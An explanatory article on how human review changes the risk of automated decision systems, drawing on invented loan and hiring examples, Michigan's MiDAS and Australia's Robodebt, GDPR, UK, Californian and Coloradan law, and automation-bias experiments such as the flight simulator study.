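# Fully automated decisions and decision support: when human review changes the risk of a system

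## What automated decisions and decision support are

A fully automated decision about a person takes effect without anyone assessing the case first, as when a bank's software rejects a loan application or an agency's software stops a benefit. A decision support system gives a score, rank or recommendation to a person who makes the decision, such as a judge who reads a risk score before setting bail or a recruiter who works down a ranked list of candidates. Employers, lenders, insurers, welfare agencies, courts and hospitals use both, and several legal systems attach different duties to each.

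Neither automated decisions nor decision support requires artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers both systems that follow fixed rules and systems that learn patterns from past cases in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Australia's Robodebt, among the most damaging automated systems any government has run, did little more than spread a person's annual income evenly across the fortnights of the year.

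### One loan application, two systems

In an invented example, a woman applies online to a bank for a loan of €8,000. The bank's software gathers the income and rent she typed in, her account history, and a file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts. A model uses this data to calculate a score, here an estimated 14% chance that she will fail to repay. The software then compares the score with a threshold, the cut-off that determines which action follows.

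Someone at the bank chose that threshold, and the choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If the bank earns €600 on a loan that a customer repays and loses €5,400 on one that goes bad, lending breaks even at the default probability p where 5,400 × p = 600 × (1 − p), which is 10%. So the bank refuses anyone who scores 10% or more. This calculation includes only the bank's gains and losses, not what an applicant loses by being refused.

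The applicant's score of 14% is above the threshold. A fully automated system records a refusal, and a minute later she receives a notice giving a standard reason, such as adverse credit history. A decision-support system calculates the same score but only recommends refusal, and a loan officer makes the decision. The officer sees that the unpaid debt in her credit file belongs to somebody with the same name and a different date of birth. Without that debt, her score would have been 4%, so the officer approves the loan. This is an override, a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's output.

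The two systems are identical up to the threshold. If the officer had clicked "accept" without opening the credit file, the notice would have been identical too.

The refusal would have been a false positive, because the system flagged her as a future defaulter and she would have repaid. A false negative is an applicant who passes and then defaults. ("Positive" means that the system flagged what it looks for, whether that is default, fraud or a tumour.) Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If 80 of 1,000 applicants would default, a bank with a 10% threshold might refuse 200 people, including 50 of the 80, which makes 150 false positives and 30 false negatives. If it lowers the threshold to 5%, it might refuse 400 people, including 68 of the 80, which makes 332 false positives and 12 false negatives.

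The bank finds out about its false negatives because those loans go bad, but it rarely finds out about its false positives, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. A lender can therefore run a system for years with little idea of how many people it wrongly turns away.

### Where a person can enter

Engineers and regulators often describe the human role by its position relative to the "loop" from data to outcome. A person *in the loop* acts before the outcome, like the loan officer above. A person *on the loop* watches many outcomes as they happen and can step in. At the bank, this might be an analyst who sees the refusal rate jump from 20% to 45% on a dashboard one morning and halts the system. The analyst has a decent chance of noticing a broken data feed but will almost certainly miss one applicant's mixed-up credit file.

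When humans are *out of the loop*, a person reviews a case only after the automated decision, if at all, and usually because the affected person asked. This is called post-decision review. It depends on the applicant understanding the notice, suspecting a mistake and having the energy to pursue it, and she goes without the loan in the meantime.

The EDPS considers oversight during live operation potentially the most consequential, because an operator can still intervene before the output takes effect. That seems right about timing, but labels such as "in the loop" describe only where a person is placed in the process. A person in the loop with forty seconds per file may change fewer outcomes than a complaints team with a week.

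Organisations also combine these arrangements. A bank can automatically approve applicants with low risk scores, automatically refuse those with very high scores and send the rest to an officer, so whether there is a human in the loop depends on the applicant's score.

### Following the machine too much, or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to rely on the absence of an alert, despite other available evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses examples from aviation. A pilot makes an error of commission by shutting down a healthy engine because an automated checklist wrongly advised it, even though the cockpit instruments indicated a problem with the other engine. A pilot makes an error of omission by letting the aircraft drift off its planned altitude because no alert sounded, even though the altimeter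 showed the discrepancy. The loan officer can make the same two errors. She can refuse the applicant because of the 14%, even though the wrong date of birth is in front of her, or she can approve a low-scoring applicant with plainly inconsistent payslips because the system raised no flag.

This definition applies only when there is "evidence that is available" to the person. As Jovchevski and colleagues point out, a person who follows a wrong instruction with nothing to contradict it does not show automation bias. In their view, neither does someone whose workload made checking unreasonable. The distinction affects how to fix a system. If an officer's screen shows only "14%, refuse", she has nothing to weigh against the score, and training her to be more sceptical will not change that.

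Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which a reviewer gives a machine's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. An officer who once saw the model make a silly mistake may start to override it on instinct, and approve people who go on to default. Jovchevski and colleagues note that researchers have studied this under the names "disuse" and "algorithm aversion". Experiments have documented both over-reliance and under-reliance, so an organisation cannot assume that its reviewers are prone to only one.

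### What a reviewer should add, and what automation adds

The case for having a person review a decision before it takes effect is that the reviewer might add facts, correct errors or use discretion. The applicant may have signed a contract for a better job last week, which the model's data would not include. The data may also be wrong, as with the debt that belonged to someone else. A reviewer may also have discretion, meaning the authority to set aside a rule that gives a bad result in a particular case. For example, if an applicant missed three payments while she was in hospital, an officer might decline to apply the rule because those payments are a poor guide to her future behaviour. This differs from correcting an error because the record was accurate and the software applied the rule properly.

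The remaining contribution is an answerable person, who should be able to explain the refusal, defend or withdraw it, and bear the consequences if it was careless. This can go wrong if the organisation keeps a reviewer mainly to have someone to blame. The EDPS warns against using human involvement to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. An officer who could not realistically have found the error is poorly placed to answer for it.

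Automation makes lending decisions faster, cheaper and more consistent, which benefits both applicants and banks. The applicant gets her answer in a minute instead of a week, and the bank can consider loans too small to justify an officer's time. Two people with the same data get the same result at any branch, whereas human officers disagree with one another and may decide differently when they are tired.

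But consistent software also repeats its mistakes. Suppose 2% of applicants are paid irregularly, and a rule misreads irregular pay as low income. In 10,000 applications, the software will wrongly decide the same 200 every time it runs. Now suppose human officers also make mistakes in 2% of cases, but scattered ones, from fatigue or a misread digit. A second officer who checks independently, with the same error rate, would repeat only about 2% of those mistakes, leaving roughly 4 wrong decisions, while running the software again would leave all 200. Any other lender that bought the same product would also refuse those 200 people.

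The arithmetic slightly overstates the benefit of human checking, because officers trained from the same manual share blind spots and their errors are not really independent. Software also has an advantage, since once somebody finds the faulty rule, a single repair corrects it for everyone. The damage from a repeated error therefore depends largely on how long it continues before someone with the power to stop it recognises that 200 separate complaints have the same cause.

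### Michigan's MiDAS, 2013–2015

After the 2008 recession, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency was in debt to the federal government, owing $3.8 billion in 2010, and a state auditor found that it may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired private vendors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which checked eligibility and looked for fraud (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency let the program issue many fraud determinations by itself. State law set fraud penalties at 400 percent, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Carr describes garnished wages, repossessed cars, foreclosures and bankruptcies among the people the agency accused.

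In August 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the results of its review of 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The agency's computer program alone had resolved 40,195 of these cases, and the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings. In the other 22,589, the program had started the case and then referred it to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of the findings.

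The gap of 41 percentage points suggests that investigators did some good, but it is much weaker evidence than an experiment, which would have assigned cases at random to the program or to an investigator. The agency did not say how cases were referred, so the two groups may have differed from the start. For instance, if the program referred cases with more evidence, those findings would have held up better whatever the investigators did.

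An earlier figure suggests how much the mix of cases can affect the reversal rate. Many accounts of MiDAS quote an error rate of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported from a partial review of about 22,000 computer-only cases. If those cases are among the 40,195, the agency must have reversed only about three quarters of the rest. The reversal rate could therefore differ by nearly twenty points between two batches of cases that no investigator had reviewed.

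The comparison could also miss a benefit of human review, because the agency reviewed only cases that ended in a penalty. If an investigator found a claimant innocent and dropped the referral, the case was not counted. The 44% therefore covers only accusations that investigators let stand, and does not show how many false ones they stopped.

According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, most of the reversals involved claimants who had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. These cases were false positives for fraud but true positives for overpayment. A wage database doesn't record intent, but a person might learn about it by talking to the claimant, which is a reason to think human review could help here.

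Still, 44% is a very high reversal rate for findings that staff had helped make. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account of the cases with staff involvement, explains much of it. In 72% of the reversals up to that point, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who worked in January and February and claimed benefits in March would then appear to have earned wages in March and hidden them. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Investigators had taken part in these cases, but human review does little to catch an error that the reviewer's own procedure repeats.

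The agency stopped automatic fraud determinations in August 2015 and gave the task to trained staff. In January 2024 a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the people affected, nearly nine years after the litigation began.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made much the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. Its Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, had for years compared the earnings that benefit recipients reported with those their employers reported to the tax office, and treated a mismatch as a reason to look further. Each year, compliance officers took about 20,000 of the files with the largest discrepancies, checked existing records, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the discrepancy, required the employer to give more specific pay information. The department might raise a debt only after these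 checks. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces this account from the overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme.

Under Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016, the mismatch alone could produce a debt. The software prompted the recipient to explain the mismatch on a website. If she did not respond, could not document her earnings or confirmed the annual total, the software divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period and recalculated her benefit.

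Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, A$13,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her employer has accurately told the tax office that she earned A$13,000 that year, but not when she earned it. The software spreads this over 26 fortnights, which gives her an income of A$500 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of those 13 fortnights. She is billed for A$2,600 that she does not owe, and a 10% penalty brings the total to A$2,860.

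Australian law based benefit entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight. The averaged figure is right only for someone whose pay was steady throughout the period, and people who move in and out of benefits are more likely than most to have had uneven pay.

The savings depended on removing the officers. The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years, which would have taken more than four decades at the old pace. It left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online, and told officers to send callers to the website. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compiled by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes a whistleblower's complaint that officers were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence that people had already provided. Only the supposed debtor had a chance to correct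 the figure before it became a debt, and might need payslips from five years earlier to do so, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months.

Only about 40% of the people contacted in the pilots had responded, and the Royal Commission said that on those results 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. The department went ahead without a proper evaluation. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, described the debts as accurate decisions on the information available to the department at the time. That is a poor standard of accuracy, because the department had stopped collecting the information that would have proved the debts wrong. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation,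 and that another had misled colleagues preparing the original proposal for Cabinet. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

Averaging continued until after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it did not comply with the law. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts worth A$1.751 billion. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the Commission's finding that in the online phase there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear path to review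 for people affected by automated decisions, published business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine, and a body with the power to audit such systems.

Robodebt involved human reviewers at first. In 2015, before the website existed, the department's staff handled cases manually, but when a recipient did not reply, they relied on tax office figures to raise the debt, as the automated system later did. This amounted to nominal review, in which a person signs off but in practice does not affect the outcome. Compliance officers in earlier years had time to investigate, could demand records from employers, and could close a file without raising a debt. Their work was much closer to meaningful review, in which someone has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome, and uses them.

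An organisation chart would show a person in the same place in both arrangements. An assessment of any system that makes or advises on decisions about people should therefore establish whether the person in it changes outcomes, and whether those changes are improvements.

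## Working out which kind of system you have

An organisation's own description of its system is a poor guide to what people do in it. "A recruiter decides" can be true for a few applicants and false for the rest. A more reliable method is to trace the path from the data to each outcome:

1. List every outcome for a person that the system can lead to.
2. Ask of each outcome whether it takes effect if nobody acts on the case.
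3. Where somebody does act, check whether she sees anything besides the system's output.

If an outcome takes effect when nobody acts, the decision is fully automated. If somebody acts but sees only the system's output, her review is nominal. If she sees more than the output, the system is probably decision support, although you can't tell from the path between output and outcome alone whether she uses the extra information.

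People can easily leave outcomes off the list because they remember the ones that need approval and forget the ones that happen without it. Delays, higher prices, held payments and provisional measures are all outcomes, and so is a place so far down a queue that nobody reaches it. An automatic freeze on a bank account over suspected fraud can count as a significant decision, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance on automated decision-making from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. If an agency's software stops a benefit "pending review", the claimant loses the money from the first day, and the stop is automated even if a caseworker decides a month later whether to make it permanent.

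Asking what happens by default also shows whose failure to act decides the outcome. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, a welfare recipient who did not reply to the department got a debt without any official having to act. One system can also be of both kinds. A bank that refers only applicants with middling scores to an officer has decision support for those applicants and full automation for everyone else.

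One system can also automate one decision about a person and support a human in making another. Suppose a hospital's software sorts scans by urgency and a radiologist reads them all. The radiologist makes the diagnosis, so for diagnosis the software is decision support. But the software can send a scan to the back of the queue before anyone has looked at it. This hardly matters if the radiologist clears the queue every day, but if the queue is three weeks long, the software has made a decision about the patient's care by delaying the diagnosis.

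For the third step, someone has to sit at the reviewer's screen. The reviewer needs information that the system did not produce, such as the original documents or a conversation with the person the decision is about. A written summary next to a score is not additional evidence if the same software wrote it, although it may look like it.

### One thousand applicants for three jobs

In another invented example, a company advertises three identical jobs and receives 1,000 applications. A tool scores each applicant's CV and written answers and ranks the applicants. Recruiters open the top 50 files, interview 12 people and hire three. When the jobs are filled, the software emails everyone else. The company tells applicants that a recruiter makes every hiring decision.

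| Outcome | People | What happened first |
|---|---|---|
| Job offer | 3 | A recruiter read the file and interviewed the applicant |
| Rejection after an interview | 9 | A recruiter read the file and interviewed the applicant |
| Rejection after reading | 38 | A recruiter read the CV and answers |
| Rejection without reading | 950 | The software sent an email |

The company rejected 997 people, and 950 of those rejections (95%) were fully automated. No recruiter could have reversed the rejection of a good applicant ranked 300th, because nobody opened that file.

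The ranking and the stopping point together produce the rejections, though perhaps nobody at the company intended this. The tool's vendor can truthfully say that its product only ranks people, and the recruiters can truthfully say that they stopped at 50 because they had found enough good candidates.

Suppose instead that a recruiter selects the remaining 950 names and clicks "reject all". A person has acted, but she saw only names and ranks, so her review is nominal. If she first reads 20 of the lower-ranked files to check the ranking, she may learn something useful about the tool, but the other 930 rejections are still automated.

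To give everyone a real human review, recruiters would have to read those 950 files, which would take 47.5 hours at three minutes each. Clicking through them at five seconds each would take about 80 minutes and leave a similar-looking record, unless the company logs which files recruiters open and for how long.

### What the ICO found in recruitment

Real employers have made this mistake. In 2026 the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, reported on the use of automated recruitment tools by about 30 employers. Most of them thought they had decision support, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that in practice these employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

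Most of the ICO's evidence concerned low scorers. It often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at these candidates' scores or answers, and the employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but she starts with the greens, looks at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one.

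So a single vacancy can include both kinds of decision. A manager properly assesses the successful candidate, but rejects other candidates with a click, based on their scores. The problem is hard for an employer to notice because its managers remember and discuss the applications they actually read.

The findings don't show how common this is across the economy, because the ICO's sample was small, at about 30 employers, and not random. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely. Zinc was surveying its own market, so I would not rely on the exact figure, but it suggests that the practice is widespread.

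### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 22, an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The GDPR's preamble gives online credit refusals and e-recruiting without human intervention as examples.

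Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by adding a human reviewer. European data protection authorities limited this option in their guidelines on automated decisions, first adopted in 2017. Under the guidelines, an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and someone who routinely applies a system's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

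In the hiring example, Article 22 therefore covers the 950 rejections whether the software sends them or a recruiter clicks "reject all". It does not cover the 50 applicants whose files a recruiter read, provided she could and did form her own view.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave a general outline but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

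The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the bureau would owe people no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

This changes how to trace a decision's path through two organisations. Suppose the 14% default score in the earlier loan example came from a credit bureau, and the bank's officers refused almost everyone with a score like that. The bureau would then have made an automated decision under Article 22, even if an officer signed every refusal. Likewise, if an outside vendor ranks the 1,000 job applicants, the vendor may be the one deciding about the 950, because the employer relies only on the ranking.

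The judgment did not define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal, which is a clear example of strong reliance. It is much less clear whether a lender relies strongly on the score if its officers approve a third of low-scoring applicants.

The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that people do not always reach decisions in a better or more transparent way than automated systems do. Article 22 determines which duties apply, but an organisation has to find out separately whether its reviewers reduce errors.

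Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, and would let an organisation rely on contractual necessity even where a human could have made the decision. It keeps the word "solely", so organisations would still have to work out whether their human involvement is real. The present wording applies until the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt a change.

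### The UK test: "no meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO regards this as clarifying its earlier guidance, under which rubber-stamping already didn't count as meaningful involvement.

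The ICO's draft guidance has five criteria for human review. The reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect the outcome, be able to influence it, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. She should also be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the decision. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. Having people design the system or type in the data is not enough either.

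The 950 rejections fail the first criterion of this test. Reading only the high scorers' files is not enough, so the employer has two options. It can arrange a real review of each candidate, or it can accept that it makes automated decisions and apply the legal safeguards, which include a route to human review afterwards.

Simple rules that people set in advance are an exception. The ICO gives the example of a business that accepts only certain payment cards, where the software applies a choice that a human has already made. If the jobs legally required a driving licence and the software removed everyone without one, the employer could argue that this was the same kind of rule. It could not easily argue this for the top-50 cut-off because, although a person chose the number 50, the software evaluated each applicant to determine who fell below it.

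The ICO published this guidance for consultation on 31 March 2026, and it was still a draft in June. The statutory wording is already law, but an employer should check for a final version of the guidance before relying on its details.

### California's test: "substantially replace"

California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply when a business uses technology to "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means using its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026), a commentary for the privacy association IAPP, that human involvement has three parts. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the power to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

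The recruiters probably meet all three parts for the 50 people whose files they read. They analysed nothing for the other 950, so the ranking tool substantially replaced them in those decisions.

According to Zweifel-Keegan, the rules also apply only to businesses that meet one of three thresholds in California's privacy law: annual revenue above roughly $28 million, personal information from at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A small employer that meets none of these could use the same ranking tool and have no duties under the rules. The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not insurance or public benefits as separate categories.

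### Colorado's test: "materially influence"

Colorado's law can cover software that influences a decision even when a person makes that decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed by the governor in May 2026, replaced a 2024 AI law that had never taken effect. It covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the options. Incidental and clerical uses don't count.

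The law would generally not cover a tool that only summarises or organises the 1,000 CVs for a recruiter. If the tool also labels some applicants a "strong match", it produces a classification and may well be covered. The Colorado General Assembly also excluded activities relating to fraud prevention technology, so an agency running a system like Michigan's MiDAS might argue that the law does not apply, even though public benefits are on the list.

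The state attorney general's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, add a presumption. As Staney describes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), a commentary for recruiters, Rule 6.2 presumes material influence when a system produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided:

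- She independently reviewed substantial information other than the output.
- She had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- She had the authority and subject-matter expertise for her own review.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

Under Rule 6.3, the presumption applies to a hiring manager who studies work samples and interviews every candidate, because the manager also sees their AI scores. The employer can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the manager's review, but cannot do so if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

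In the 1,000-applicant example, the employer might rebut the presumption for the 50 people whose files its recruiters read. It would need records of what the recruiters looked at and how long they spent. It has no such argument for the other 950, because their rank was the reason nobody opened their files.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Staney reported on 3 December that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, and that a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI had put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge's decision. Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring cases, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. The rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection as well as new applications, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

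### The dispute over Colorado's presumption

Business groups objected to both the law's low threshold and the presumption. The CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, argued that counting any non-trivial factor sets a much lower threshold than California's and could discourage innovation and disrupt routine business. The US Chamber of Commerce objected to the October draft, which presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that this confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption, which Crenshaw argued would penalise accuracy and weaken the incentive to use human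 review at all.

The Chamber was right that a recruiter's agreement with a tool is weak evidence that the tool influenced the decision. Suppose a tool and a recruiter each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 95% of candidates, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree 90.5% of the time even if the recruiter never sees the tool's answer.

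Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption no longer requires the reviewer to agree with the score. Seeing the score is enough, and disagreement now counts as evidence for the employer. This change answers the complaint about correlation, but it also broadens the presumption, which is probably not what the Chamber wanted.

By contrast, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay jointly urged the attorney general to strengthen the rules. The best argument for a presumption is that the employer holds nearly all the evidence. A rejected applicant cannot learn whether a recruiter spent ten minutes on her file or never opened it, while the employer can easily record this. If neither side can prove what happened, it seems fair for the employer to bear the consequences, since it could have kept a record.

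The presumption still has a weakness because employers can manufacture some of the evidence. A company could encourage recruiters to reject the tool's advice occasionally so that its records contain disagreements. Those overrides would help the company's legal position whether or not they were correct, and some applicants would be worse off because of them.

### The EU AI Act's exception for preparatory tasks

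The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, which it judges first by what a system is for. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, assessing creditworthiness and determining eligibility for public benefits. Systems with these uses must meet extra requirements, including human oversight under Article 14. Unlike the GDPR, the Act applies only to AI, so software that only follows rules written by people, such as Robodebt's averaging, would probably fall outside it.

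Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must do one of four jobs: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. Translating applications or indexing them for search could count as preparation.

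The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as their likely performance at work. The ranking tool does this when it ranks applicants by suitability, so it is not exempt, even if it only prepares a list for recruiters. It is high-risk for all 1,000 applicants, including the 50 whose files a recruiter read, and hiring more recruiters would not change this.

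The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in the Digital Omnibus, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to move the start date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The profiling rule is still the important point for anyone building a tool now.

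### What each test encourages organisations to do

Under the GDPR, the UK test and California's rules, a human reviewer can take a system out of scope, so an organisation has a reason to hire one even if the reviews are no use. For the 950 unread applicants, a real review would take 47.5 hours and a nominal one about 80 minutes. If the regulator can't tell them apart, the nominal review gives the employer the same legal benefit and saves about 46 hours.

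All three regimes define what a real review involves in order to prevent token ones, but somebody has to check that reviews meet the definition. Organisations probably have less reason to fake a review in the UK, where they can usually make automated decisions as long as they apply the safeguards. Under the GDPR, an organisation may have no lawful basis for the automated decision, so it has more to gain from a token sign-off. The SCHUFA judgment reduces that gain for companies that sell scores, because a sign-off at the lender does not take the credit bureau out of scope if the lender draws strongly on the score.

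In Colorado, the employer gains nothing from 80 minutes of clicking, because the ranking still influenced the outcome and the clicks are not evidence of independent review. A real review may help the employer rebut the presumption, but the incentive to do one is limited, since the employer has to pay for the review and the records without being certain that the argument will succeed. Some employers may give everyone the required notices and skip real review, so Crenshaw's concern about incentives still applies, though less strongly.

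The AI Act creates a different temptation, to relabel the software. A vendor gains nothing under the Act by adding a reviewer to a ranking tool, but it might call the ranking "sorting" or the score a "search result" and claim the preparatory exception. Tracing the path quickly exposes this. If people near the bottom of the "search results" get a rejection that nobody has considered, the effect on them is the same whatever the ranking is called.

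An employer that recruits in several of these places can use much the same records for all of them. For each applicant, it should log whether a reviewer opened the file before the outcome took effect, what the reviewer saw besides the system's output, how long they had to review it, and whether their decision differed from the system's recommendation.

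## How automation bias affects people who review a machine's advice

A log can show that a reviewer opened a file and spent three minutes on it, but not whether she had already made up her mind based on the machine's score. Psychologists have studied this influence since the 1990s by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. In these experiments, people often follow wrong advice and also ignore good advice, sometimes in the same session.

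### The flight simulator experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students fly a simple flight simulator, half of them with a computerised aid. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point on a map. The aid announced these events and which button to press. The researchers told the students who had the aid that it could be wrong, but that the gauges and map were always right.

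Each student faced 100 events in a little over an hour. The aid was right about 88 of them, stayed silent for six and gave a wrong instruction for six. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research, gives the average scores:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | about 6 |
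| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the automated aid made errors of omission, missing on average 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, against 0.18 for students without it. They also made errors of commission, following on average 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Of the students with the aid, 23% followed all six.

In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students with an automated aid got five more events right over the whole session than students without one, but did worse on the 12 events where the aid failed. The abstract's statement that the unaided students outperformed the others is true only of those 12 events. The aid raised students' scores by about 0.13 per event when it was right and lowered them by about 0.5 per event when it failed. If students had responded in the same way to a less reliable aid, the benefit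 would have disappeared at a failure rate of around 20%.

On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Although they underestimated its reliability, relying on it still led them to make errors that unaided students almost never made.

### Why people miss a machine's errors

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and each predicts something different about a reviewer's mistakes.

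One possible cause of automation bias is anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls their own estimate towards it. A loan officer who sees a machine's estimate of 14% starts from 14% and adjusts, usually by too little. If anchoring is at work, her estimate should fall between the number she saw and the one she would have reached alone, whether the number came from a machine or a colleague. Some screens probably make this worse. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes software for Spanish prison staff with one button to validate the system's assessment and another to modify it, so staff never have to state their own judgement.

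People may also search for less evidence once they have an answer. On this account, a reviewer misses the error because she never looks for contradicting evidence, though she would use it if she saw it. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine that a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They made 18 choices in which the reliability of the sources varied, and they knew how reliable each source was. They mostly went with the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average was 0.01. Students who were given both readings therefore showed no general preference for the computer, which suggests that the simulator errors probably came from failing to check the gauges. However, the choices were hypothetical, and some students did consistently favour one source.

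Attention may also fall when errors are rare. If 98 of every 100 outputs are right, a reviewer learns from experience that checking rarely finds an error. If so, reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors as the system improves. Testing this properly requires long sessions with very few errors, which are expensive because each participant produces so little data. Most of the experiments below plant errors much more often, so they provide little evidence about this mechanism.

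Reviewers are likely to accept more of a machine's advice when they have less time per case, because checking advice takes longer than accepting it, especially when the files are long. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier studies in which complex tasks and time pressure appeared to increase over-reliance. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on organisational responsibility, cites evidence that reducing people's mental load reduces automation bias. Accepting advice without checking it may sometimes be a sensible response to an impossible workload, and Jovchevski and colleagues would not call that bias.

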